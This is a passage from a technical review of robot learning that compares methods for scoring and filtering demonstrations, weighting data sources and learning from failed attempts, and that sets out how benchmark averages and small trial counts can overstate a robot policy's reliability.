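The student succeeded in 36.0 per cent of attempts when trained on unfiltered data and 62.7 per cent when trained on only clean data. The five scorers that ignored the states detected the dropped object at or near chance level, and none clearly improved the student. The nearest-neighbour scorer recovered 12 of the 26.7 percentage points lost, or 45 per cent (the paper's text gives about a third). Trajectory alignment detected the defect almost as well but recovered hardly any of the loss, so a good detection score doesn't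 guarantee a better student.

Bedi suggests that shaking is easier to overcome because it pushes the actions in different directions, and these errors largely cancel out over many demonstrations. Opening the gripper too early repeats the same error in the same part of the task, so more data doesn't average it away.

The results come from one simple task and three training runs per condition, and the smaller differences in success are within the variation between runs. Bedi also chose the dropped object partly because it hardly shows in the action statistics. A check at the end of each episode would probably have caught most of these demonstrations, since the object never reached the goal. The audit didn't include CUPID, QoQ or any other influence method.

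### Two cheaper scores

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a motion measure that needs no test runs, training or labels. They split the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and add up the power in all of them:

$$W = \sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{\Omega}\,|X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

X_d(Ω) is the strength of frequency Ω in direction d. The idea is that shaky movements contain more high frequencies, so a lower W should mean a better demonstration. Scoring a task's dataset took about ten seconds, compared with 300 minutes for DemInf and 360 for CUPID.

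Sojib and colleagues removed the worst-scoring half of the demonstrations for two simulated tasks. They used RoboMimic and a second dataset recorded by 15 untrained people, and trained models on either exact states or images. Removing the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 58 to 74 per cent, about level with DemInf's 71 per cent. They also asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. A π0.5 model fine-tuned on each person's full set of demonstrations succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts on average. Fine-tuning without the worst 40 per cent of demonstrations raised this to 38 per cent.

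However, the formula may not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies equals the number of timesteps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the movement jerky but leave this total unchanged. W rises steeply with duration, roughly quadrupling when the same path is followed at half the speed. Since RoboMimic's less skilled operators were also slower, the metric may work mainly by removing slow demonstrations, unless the code differs from the published formula. Sojib and colleagues compared the metric with path length and jerk but not with duration.

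CUPID averaged 53 per cent success in the same experiments, which is worse than training on the unfiltered data. Removing half the data was likely to hurt on the square nut task, where Agia and colleagues had found nearly every demonstration useful. That doesn't explain the result on the can task with untrained demonstrators, where CUPID's selection lowered success from 31 to 21 per cent while the spectral metric raised it to 86 per cent.

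*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both test runs and extra training by using an existing model. Its method, PICKER, selects useful demonstrations from other tasks to help fine-tune a pretrained model for a new task that has only a few of its own. It runs the model on every recording and measures the error, the difference between what the model predicted and what it should have predicted. A step from another task scores well if the model represents it much like a step in the new task and makes an error in the same direction on both.

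This is a shortcut to the comparison of gradients in QoQ. If the model's last layer multiplies a representation φ by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is the product of its error e and φ. The similarity of two gradients is then

$$\langle \nabla_1, \nabla_2\rangle = \langle \phi_1,\phi_2\rangle\,\langle e_1,e_2\rangle$$

and both factors are available without computing a gradient. For the more complex output networks in current robot models, this is only an approximation.

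One of the new tasks was to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. STRAP, which selects demonstrations that look similar, chose 23 that came from the same scene but put the book in the front compartment. PICKER chose only four of those, along with 22 that came from a different scene but put the book in the back.

PICKER can also select for operator skill. On three RoboMimic tasks, 76 per cent of the demonstrations it selected came from the better operators, compared with 30 per cent in a random selection. Student policies trained on its selections had an average success rate of 58.2 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for random selection and 57.3 per cent for STRAP.

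| Method | Test runs of the student | Labels or examples | Training before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success filter | None | Success or failure of every episode | None |
| Spectral metric | None | None | None |
| CUPID | 25 to 100 per task | Success or failure of each test run | A policy on all the data |
| QoQ | None, or about 20 | About 10 good demonstrations, or labelled test runs | A policy on all the data |
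| PICKER | None | A few demonstrations of the new task | None, but needs a pretrained model |

### Correct movements with wrong instructions

A vision-language-action model also learns from the instruction attached to each episode. A recording of a robot picking up a bottle might be mislabelled "place bottle in box". If the movement is smooth and successful, a success filter and a motion measure will both pass it, but the model will learn to connect the wrong movement with those words.

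*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors with a method called MMPF. MMPF compares each episode with the others, separately for each camera and for the robot's joint readings. In each comparison, it checks the labels of the 30 most similar episodes and measures how close the episode is to the average episode of each task. From these results it calculates a probability for each possible label, then combines the probabilities from all the data sources, giving more weight to the more confident predictions. If the most probable label differs from the recorded one, MMPF flags the episode and suggests a correction.

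The researchers tested this on their Table dataset, 1,260 real-robot demonstrations in which the robot had to focus on, drive to, pick up or place a mug or some paper. They gave 30 per cent of the episodes a wrong instruction, trained π0.5 models on the data and ran each model 80 times, 20 for each type of action. The comparison method was Confident Learning, which finds label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities.

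| Treatment of flagged episodes | Focus (%) | Drive to (%) | Pick up (%) | Place (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 85 | 65 | 50 | 73.8 |
| Removed, MMPF | 100 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 78.8 |
| Relabelled, MMPF | 100 | 100 | 95 | 65 | 90.0 |
| Removed, Confident Learning | 85 | 80 | 45 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Relabelled, Confident Learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 85.0 |

Using MMPF to remove mislabelled episodes produced only four more successes in 80 attempts, which could be chance. Relabelling them produced 13 more, which is unlikely to be chance. The movements in the mislabelled episodes were good, so deleting nearly a third of the dataset threw away useful examples of control. On a second real-robot dataset, with bottles and mugs, relabelling with MMPF raised success from 62.5 to 77.5 per cent over 40 attempts. Confident Learning, whose suggested labels were right only about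 two-thirds of the time on that dataset, brought no improvement.

In simulation, the benefit of filtering depended on whether the student needed the instruction to identify the task. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, removing the flagged episodes raised success from 58.7 to 77.5 per cent. On its Object tasks, success fell slightly, from 86.2 to 83.2 per cent, probably because the arrangement of objects already reveals the task. When Holk and colleagues kept those scenes but asked for a different object, filtering raised success from 15.0 to 30.9 per cent, which showed that much of the harm from the flagged episodes had not been visible in the standard test.

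MMPF assumes that tasks come from a fixed list, that each task has several episodes, and that most labels are right. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, whereas real annotators may make subtler mistakes or describe one task in many different words.

### From one task to many

Most of these methods were shown to work on a few hundred demonstrations of one task. Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to larger models. Agia and colleagues used small single-task policies to select demonstrations for knot-tying and for the recycling bin, and fine-tuning the larger model π0 on the same selections improved its performance on those tasks. π0's earlier training had therefore not taught it to ignore bad demonstrations. However, each dataset covered only one task.

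Jeong and colleagues tested several methods on much larger pools of demonstrations from many tasks. The table gives the average success rate (%) on the new tasks for the models they fine-tuned, Octo and SmolVLA.

| Pool | Model | All data | Random selection | QoQ | PICKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100 (4,500 demonstrations) | Octo | 30.4 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| LIBERO-100 | SmolVLA | 30.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
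| LIBERO-X (2,114) | Octo | 12.1 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| LIBERO-X | SmolVLA | 19.6 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| RoboCasa365 (29,732) | Octo | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 19.5 |

QoQ, which had beaten its best rival by 30 percentage points on the banana task, now did about as well as random selection in four of the five comparisons. PICKER did better, but its lead over random selection shrank to 0.9 points on the largest pool, where no method scored above 19.8 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair to QoQ, since Jeong and colleagues adapted it themselves, and predicting which other tasks will help with a new one is a harder problem than telling a success from a failure.

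The computation and testing required are another obstacle. Calculating CUPID's scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the number of test runs grows with the number of tasks. A model with Gato's 604 tasks would need 60,400 runs at 100 per task. At a minute each, that is about 1,000 hours, which is feasible in simulation but not on a single robot.

### How much of each dataset to use

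For large multi-task datasets, researchers more often decide how much weight to give each source. Adding more sources doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same model on four successively larger mixtures, starting with part of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many robots. They then fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations of each test task. The LIBERO figures are for models whose image and language network stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

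| Robot data used in pretraining | LIBERO (%) | RoboCasa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 45.1 |
| Open X-Embodiment selection | 77.3 | 54.7 |
| + other real robots | 73.8 | 48.8 |
| + simulated robots | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| + robots controlled by joint positions | 75.1 | 50.0 |

Every mixture beat no pretraining, but the smallest one did best on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that data from very different robots interferes. Dilution could also contribute, because if every model trained for the same number of steps, each added source left fewer steps for the Open X-Embodiment data, which may have been the most relevant to the tests.

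Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, learn the weights automatically. They build on Re-Mix, a 2024 method that adapted the idea from language models. An obvious approach would be to give more weight to the sources with the highest training loss, but those may simply be noisy. ProMix therefore trains a small reference model on an equal mixture and freezes it. It then trains a second small model and gives more weight to the sources on which that model lags behind the reference:

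$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_i p_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

L_i is the loss on source i and p_i is its weight. Suppose the new model and the reference model both have a loss of 0.90 on a noisy source, while on another source the new model has a loss of 0.60 and the reference 0.50. Weighting by raw loss would favour the noisy source, where neither model is improving, but weighting by the difference between the two models' losses favours the other source. An extra term prevents one source from getting nearly all the weight.

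The researchers tested the weights on 9,500 real-robot episodes from seven sources. Half of the episodes showed table wiping, so sampling each source in proportion to its size did worst, with an average success rate of 64.1 per cent. Equal weights reached 68.4 per cent, hand-chosen weights 70.3, the researchers' own re-run of Re-Mix 74.8 and ProMix 76.2. The gap between the last two is too small to show which is better, but ProMix's search takes 11 GPU-hours for a final model of any size, compared with 192 for Re-Mix with a 7-billion-parameter model. On its worst source, ProMix's student succeeded in 68.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 51.4 per cent for equal weights and 54.2 per cent for ProMix without the reference model.

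The source weights found with the small model also helped the 7-billion-parameter model, so searching with a small model can be useful for a large one. But 9,500 episodes is very little data compared with the 10,000 hours or more in recent robot datasets, and ProMix doesn't remove bad episodes within a source.

In principle, the same method could counteract the bias of a success filter if researchers treated hard starts as a separate source. But it would give hard starts more weight only if the reference model had learned them better than the new model had. If there are few successful recordings of hard starts, the reference model may also do badly on them, and Sima and colleagues warn that this makes the weights unreliable.

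## Can a model surpass its teachers or learn from their failures?

A model trained by plain imitation can beat all of its teachers if they make different mistakes and it always picks their most common action. It can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Learning from failures also requires information about which attempts or actions went badly, from rewards, labels or a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. Several recent robot models get this information by practising, but most of that work improves performance on one task at a time.

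### Three teachers with different mistakes

A student that takes each action as often as its teachers did can only match their average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for single decisions, the best teacher always does at least as well as such a student. To beat all its teachers, the student has to take the common actions more often than they did.

Lowering the temperature makes the student choose its most probable actions more often. A temperature of τ usually means raising each action's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the student gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.98 and 0.02. At temperatures near zero, the student almost always takes the more probable action, which amounts to a majority vote among its teachers.

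Suppose three teachers steer a gripper left or right, each supplies a third of the data, and each chooses the correct direction 70 per cent of the time. The value of taking their majority vote depends on how their mistakes are related.

| The teachers' mistakes | Correct choices by the student (%) |
|---|---|
| All three are wrong in the same situations | 70 |
| Each is wrong in its own situations, independently of the others | 78.4 |
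| No two are ever wrong in the same situation | 100 |
| Each slips at random, afresh on every visit | 100 |

The second figure is the chance that at least two of the three are right, 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3. In the last row, the correct action makes up 70 per cent of the examples in every situation, so even one teacher would be enough. All four figures assume plenty of data and a student that learns the proportions exactly.

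A vote can also find the correct action when most teachers don't know it. Suppose each of ten teachers has mastered a different tenth of the situations and picks at random among four actions elsewhere. In any situation, the one competent teacher supplies 10 per cent of the examples, all of them correct. The nine who guess supply the other 90 per cent, split evenly among the four actions at 22.5 per cent each. The correct action therefore makes up 32.5 per cent of the examples and wins the vote. If the nine shared a strong enough preference for one wrong action, that action would win.

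Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. The models' only input was the text of the moves. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them.

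The gain came from a few decisive positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of its moves that matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. We would expect this if weak players make occasional blunders that differ from person to person.

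Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1,500 model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied, so there are fewer individual errors to cancel out. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but three models are too few to establish the cause. The researchers also say their results show only that the models removed errors, and give no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

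*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can surpass its data sources. It can select the right expert for each question, if experts mostly produce data within their own expertise, or it can combine knowledge spread across several experts. The experiments used a controlled setting, and the framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

In control tasks, majority voting might explain why JAT beat the scripted bot on Pickup Dist, though nobody has tested this. Voting has clear limits on robots. When operators share a habit of pausing above a socket, a student that always takes the most probable action may never push. A student trained on squared error outputs the mean action, so it can't choose the most common one.

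### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning keeps the weak episodes and tells the model how well each one went. *Decision Transformer*, published by Chen, Lu and colleagues in 2021, gives the model an extra input at every timestep, the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, G_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k\ge t} r_k$$

During training, G_t, the total reward still to come, is taken from the recording, so the model learns what play with a return of 50 looks like as well as play with a return of 400. At test time, the user sets G to a high value and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Gato's filter would have removed most of the weaker episodes, but this model still learns about the game from them.

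A user who wants one model to play many games doesn't know what counts as a high return in each. Lee, Nachum and colleagues dealt with this in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), which learned dozens of Atari games from recordings of agents in training. Their model first predicts how likely each return is from the current position, and then shifts those probabilities towards the high ones:

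$$P(G \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(G)\,e^{\kappa G}$$

Suppose low, medium and high returns have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and count as 0, 0.5 and 1 on a common scale. With κ = 10, the probability of choosing the high return as the target rises from 5 to about 97 per cent. The target is still a return that the model predicts is possible, which matters because the model has no examples to imitate for a return that never appeared in the data.

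The main objection concerns games of chance, where a high return may reflect luck. Suppose a safe move always earns 6 points, and a gamble earns 10 points one time in five and otherwise nothing. If the teachers chose each move half the time, every episode that earned 10 points contains the gamble. A model asked for 10 points therefore always gambles and averages 2 points, less than the 6 it would get if asked for 6.

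By Bayes' rule, the conditioned model's probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid o, G) \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid o)\;P(G \mid o, a)$$

so it favours actions that could have produced the requested return, which may not be the actions with the best average. If each action has only one possible outcome, the two coincide and the problem disappears.

Gato's 80 per cent filter also keeps lucky episodes, but does less harm in this example. The teachers average 4 points, so the threshold is about 3.2. The filter keeps all the safe episodes and the one gamble in five that paid off. A student trained on the kept episodes will gamble a sixth of the time and average 5.3 points, compared with 4 for plain imitation.

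### Joining the good parts of different episodes

Another weakness of labelling whole episodes is that a failed episode can contain good actions. Suppose that in one episode a robot arm reaches a button in 10 steps but then pushes beside it. In another, the arm wanders for 40 steps before reaching the button and pushes it correctly. A success filter keeps only the second episode, and a model conditioned on success learns to imitate its wandering route.

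Offline reinforcement learning can use the best part of each. It estimates the value Q of every recorded action from the reward and the value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,V(s')$$

In the second recording, a correct push earns a reward of 1, so being just above the button is worth almost 1. Both approaches reach that state, so its value passes back to both. With γ = 0.99, the quick approach is worth about 0.90 and the wandering one 0.67. The best policy combines the quick approach from the failed episode with the push from the successful one. Q also values the gamble correctly, at 2, because it estimates the average outcome.

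The method only works if the episodes pass through similar states, and it is vulnerable to errors in Q. Suppose 32 actions are all worth 0.5, but the estimates have a random error of 0.1. The highest estimate will then average about 0.7, so the action that looks best tends to be overestimated. The problem is worse for actions that nobody recorded, because the data can't correct their estimates. A common precaution is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate.

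Offline reinforcement learning therefore helps most when the data mixes good and bad choices in the same situations and records their consequences. If every recording shows an expert doing the same thing, there is little to compare, and behaviour cloning is simpler and usually safer. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), Kumar, Hong and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning can still outperform cloning on expert data if only a few moments in an episode are critical. They also argue that offline reinforcement learning on weak but sufficiently varied data can outperform cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks.

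Mandlekar and colleagues found that how well BCQ, an offline method, performed depended on the source of the data. On recordings from an agent still in training, BCQ lifted a cube in about 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 65 per cent for a cloned policy without memory. On recordings from people, BCQ and a second offline method both did poorly.

### Imitating the process of learning

Gato's filter removed the record of how each agent improved. Algorithm Distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, trains mainly on that record. Researchers save an agent's whole learning history in order, from its first random attempts to its best play, and train a transformer to predict each next action from a long stretch of that history. The loss is ordinary imitation, but the transformer has to imitate an agent that improves over time. At test time, the transformer plays several episodes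 in a row and can improve from one to the next without any change to its weights.

Learning histories are expensive to collect and often erratic. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, imitate them by starting with a finished expert and adding noise:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(s) + \varepsilon\,u$$

Here u is a random action, and ε falls from 1 to 0 over the course of the history, so play improves from random to expert. A steady fall often produced a sudden jump in skill, so the researchers adjusted the schedule. If N is the number of steps before the noise reaches zero, the noise at step n is

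$$\varepsilon(n) = \left(1 - (n/N)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

At the halfway point, 50 per cent of the noise remains with p = 1 and 87 per cent with p = 2. Setting p = 2 suits tasks where the expert succeeds even with a lot of noise.

The recordings contain the noisy actions themselves. In the HalfCheetah experiments with noisy teachers, training on such actions ruined the student's performance at the largest noise level. Vintix can tolerate them because the preceding steps show how noisy play currently is, and the model can continue the trend.

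Polubarov and colleagues collected 222.7 million steps on 87 tasks: 45 from Meta-World, 11 from MuJoCo, 15 from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation, and 16 from a simulation of industrial control. The model has about 300 million parameters and a memory of 8,192 timesteps, enough for about 80 Meta-World episodes. But a full Meta-World history of improvement lasts 100,000 steps, so each training excerpt covers only about 8 per cent of it. In MuJoCo, an excerpt covers less than 1 per cent.

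Many of Vintix's experts came from JAT, but the researchers retrained seven Meta-World agents that were too erratic or too weak. On Push Back, this raised the expert's average return from 85.0 to 396.2. Vintix then reached a return of about 377, compared with JAT's 82.2. JAT's expert-normalised score was slightly higher, at 0.97 to Vintix's 0.95, because it was measured against a much weaker expert.

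On its training tasks, Vintix started poorly and improved over successive episodes until it scored 0.97 on MuJoCo and 0.95 on Meta-World. A model with the same design but trained only on expert play levelled off at about 0.8. A version of Vintix trained without rewards did worse and improved more slowly on Meta-World, so the model appears to use rewards to correct itself.

Adding noise also widens the state coverage, so some of the gain over expert-only data might come from seeing how the expert acts in unusual situations. Training a model on the same noisy episodes in random order would separate this effect from the effect of their order. For the comparison with JAT and REGENT, the researchers also chose the best number of practice episodes for each task, which tends to raise the scores.

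Vintix adapted well to small changes in familiar tasks. In MuJoCo, it came close to expert performance under altered gravity and viscosity, though it needed more episodes. It mostly failed on new tasks. It scored an average of 0.14 on the five Meta-World tasks left out of training, and it did worse than random play on a new two-handed task with a kettle. It also did not surpass its experts overall, which Polubarov and colleagues leave as a goal for future work.

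### RoboCat practises new tasks

Another way to overcome the limits of the recordings is to have the model record new data itself. An early example is DeepMind's RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), a 1.18-billion-parameter successor to Gato that controlled several kinds of robot arm. It received each task as a picture of the finished result. The researchers collected 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, fine-tuned the model on them, and let the resulting specialist practise on real robots. They then added recordings of this practice to the dataset and trained a new generalist on the expanded dataset.

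The researchers kept failed attempts in the data. Every episode reaches its own last image, so they used that image as the goal. If the robot tries to stack two blocks and one falls on the table, the recording becomes an example of how to reach that arrangement. The model can learn to control the arm from this example, but not how to stack the blocks.

In a smaller test, a generalist trained on demonstrations and self-generated data did better on all four tasks than one trained on the demonstrations alone. In the full version, the new generalist mostly matched or beat the specialists that had produced the practice data. It had also trained on many other tasks, which may account for some of the gain. Bousmalis and colleagues completed only one round of this process. Some tasks remained hard, such as building an inverted pyramid, which the final model did in 17 per cent of attempts and human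 operators did in 52 per cent.

RoboCat treated every recorded action, including detours and fumbles, as a good way to reach the final image because it had no estimate of which actions helped.

### π*0.6 grades its own actions

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) adds such an estimate to a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake and marks each episode as a success or a failure. A separate value network with a 670-million-parameter backbone learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Failed episodes count as a very large number of steps.

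The advantage of an action measures how much it improved that forecast:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Each step has a reward of −1, and V is minus the expected number of steps left. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, because the robot has 20 fewer steps left than first predicted. If the robot instead fumbles a cup and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −30.

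A training example gets the label "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise, so one episode can supply both good and bad examples. Human corrections always get the positive label. The model then trains by imitation on all the data, with the label as an extra input, and receives the positive label at test time.

This resembles return conditioning, but it copes better with luck. In the earlier example, the teachers average 4 points, so the safe move always has a positive advantage and the gamble has one only when it pays off, a fifth of the time. The theory behind the method gives the improved policy as

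$$\hat\pi(a\mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid o)\;P(\text{positive}\mid o,a)^{\beta}$$

The model chooses the safe move 83 per cent of the time with β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 3. Asking more strongly for good actions leads it away from the gamble, unlike asking for the highest return, which led it towards it. Amin and colleagues normally keep β at 1 and adjust the threshold instead, because high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

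The method was tested on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On varied laundry and espresso, it more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The value estimates helped even before the robot had practised. Models pretrained with advantage labels and then fine-tuned on demonstrations did better than models that learned only from demonstrations in both stages.

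The final results combine the robot's own attempts with expert corrections, so they don't show what practice alone would achieve. Amin and colleagues say corrections mostly fix large mistakes, and people can't reliably improve subtler qualities such as speed. Each model tested was also specialised for one task.

π0.7 brings those specialists' skills back into a generalist. It trains on their recordings among others, and the speed label on each episode gives its length to the nearest 500 steps. At test time, the prompt can ask for a fast episode with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model also works with incomplete ones.

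Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 matches the specialists on tasks such as making espresso, without further training on the task. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. In both cases it matched strong teachers but did not clearly surpass them. The best recordings still came from practising one task at a time.

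### Does practice carry over to new tasks?

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested whether a generalist can practise many tasks at once and get better at other tasks. They started with π0.5 and used MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks up household objects. The training sets had 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. Each set had as many scenes per object as it had objects, so the largest had 12 objects in 12 scenes each. The researchers chose the tasks so that π0.5 initially succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

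In each of ten rounds, the robot attempted every training task 20 times, and the researchers then updated the model. They compared three ways of using the attempts:

| Method | Learns from failures? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes | No | The robot model |
| Best-of-N | Yes | A separate value network |
| OGPO | Yes | The value network and the robot model |

With 144 tasks, the first round produces 2,880 attempts, of which about 840 succeed. The first method discards the failed attempts, while the other two use all 2,880 to train a value network, which estimates how good a proposed movement is for a given image and instruction.

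Best-of-N samples 32 short sequences of actions from the unchanged robot model, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value. OGPO instead trains the model to produce highly rated actions. For each recorded state, the model generates a group of possible actions, and training makes those rated above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

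All three methods improved performance on the training tasks, but the two with value networks improved it more. With several training tasks, OGPO outperformed imitation by 43 to 50 percentage points, and best-of-N outperformed it by 15 to 21.

The researchers also tested the models in eight unseen scenes for each training object, and on six unseen objects. Practising a single task made the models worse at picking up unseen objects. As the number of training tasks grew, the methods with value networks began to improve performance instead. Their largest gains over the original π0.5 were 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and 39 points with unseen objects. Imitating successes generalised much less well. With 64 training tasks, it left the model 10.6 points worse than π0.5 on unseen objects. Updating only the part of the model that produces actions reduced this loss to 2.2 points, but lowered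 performance on the training tasks by more than 12 points.

The value network seems to learn something about grasping that applies to similar shapes. In tests with a single training object, methods with a value network did better on a knife after training on a spatula than on a box. Imitation showed no such pattern. Best-of-N improved from 24 to 44 per cent on wine bottles when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Its robot model never changed, so the improvement must have come from the value network.

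OGPO did worse on those bottles, reaching only 12 per cent, below the original model. Changing the model gave larger gains on most objects but could damage skills it already had. Best-of-N is safer in that respect but slower to run. Choosing among eight proposals takes 1.6 times as long as producing one, and choosing among 32 takes 3.5 times as long.

Varying the objects mattered more than varying the scenes. Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly helped OGPO with unseen objects, while practising with eight objects in one scene each improved its performance on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Korniak and colleagues suggest that new objects require new ways of grasping, whereas a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees.

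They also compared ways of training the value network for best-of-N. Building each estimate from the next state's estimate, as in the button example, worked best with a simple squared-error loss. Predicting a distribution of final returns, which is closer to what Amin and colleagues do, worked less well across many tasks. The comparison didn't include π*0.6's method, which uses the estimates differently, so it doesn't show whether π*0.6 would do better with the other approach.

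Models that practised one task did slightly better on it than models that practised many. But one best-of-N run on 16 tasks needed about a third as many training updates as 16 separate runs for a similar improvement.

On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more in their layouts, movements and goals, neither imitation nor best-of-N improved performance on unseen tasks, even after training on 64 others. Imitation also caused a lot of forgetting, while best-of-N caused very little. The MolmoSpaces results therefore show transfer between related picking tasks, but it is unclear how far the benefit extends to other skills.

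All the experiments took place in simulation, and the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The study measures improvement over π0.5, not over the people who recorded its demonstrations. The 30 per cent starting point reflects a model working in a new simulator, so even a large gain needn't mean the robot has surpassed its human teachers.

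## How can a model that scores well still be unreliable?

A model can score well because it is compared with a weak teacher, because an average hides the tasks it fails, or because it is tested only a few times in the conditions it trained on. Success rates also don't measure how the robot did the task, so a robot that uses excessive force can score as well as a careful one.

### A good copy of a failing teacher

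JAT scored 0.96 on Assembly, a Meta-World task that its teacher never learned to do properly. The score was high because JAT's average return of 238.0 was close to the teacher's 246.0, while random actions earned 45.3. Gallouédec and colleagues list Assembly as one of two tasks that the trained agents did not solve. The teacher probably earned its points through partial progress, which Meta-World also rewards.

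The usual data checks would miss this. The teacher's returns had a standard deviation of only 3.5, so it looks like one of the most dependable in the dataset, and a filter like Gato's would keep nearly every episode.

On Disassemble, the other unsolved task, the score is mostly noise. The teacher averaged 42.8 and random play 40.3, so the formula divides by a difference of only 2.5. The student averaged 40.7, which gives a score of 0.17 with a standard deviation of 3.91 across episodes. Even averaged over 100 episodes, the score has a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so the student could be worse than random play or nearly level with its teacher.

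In the Atari game Bowling, the teacher averaged 20.4 points, less than the 23.1 for random play. The student beat its teacher with 22.4, but the formula would give it 0.26, while an exact copy of the teacher would get 1. Gallouédec and colleagues sensibly give no score for this game.

### Which average?

JAT's interquartile mean on BabyAI is 99.0 per cent, but its plain mean is 86.2 per cent. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. A model that gets full marks in 80 attempts out of 100 and nothing in the other 20 has an interquartile mean of 100 per cent, because all its failures fall in the bottom quarter.

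JAT's failures were concentrated in a few levels. It scored 0.02 on Move Two Across S8N9 and 0.48 on Boss Level No Unlock, though the paper's text mentions only the first as below 50 per cent. On Atari, six games with scores above 0.8 raise the mean to 31.1 per cent, while the interquartile mean is 14.1 per cent.

An interquartile mean is useful for comparing training methods because a few odd results have little effect on it, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know about those results. Even the average for a single task can hide them. In the game Private Eye, JAT averaged 44 points with a standard deviation of 49.6, as would result from 44 episodes scoring 100 points and 56 scoring zero.

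### What 20 successes in 20 attempts show

Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 attempts at a task, as OpenVLA did in one of RLDG's tests. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight successes is p²⁰. An exact 95 per cent interval, known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, extends down to the value of p at which that chance is 2.5 per cent:

$$p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

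A robot that fails one time in six could therefore produce this result. Fifty straight successes would raise the lower limit on the success rate to 93 per cent, and about 370 would raise it to 99 per cent.

Results near the middle of the scale are even less certain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a range of 24 to 76 per cent for five successes in ten attempts, using a slightly different formula called the Wilson interval. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks, which narrows the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way.

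These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode. Twenty attempts from one starting position give little information about any other position. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of attempts, so a hundred grasps of five new mugs give a sample size of five.

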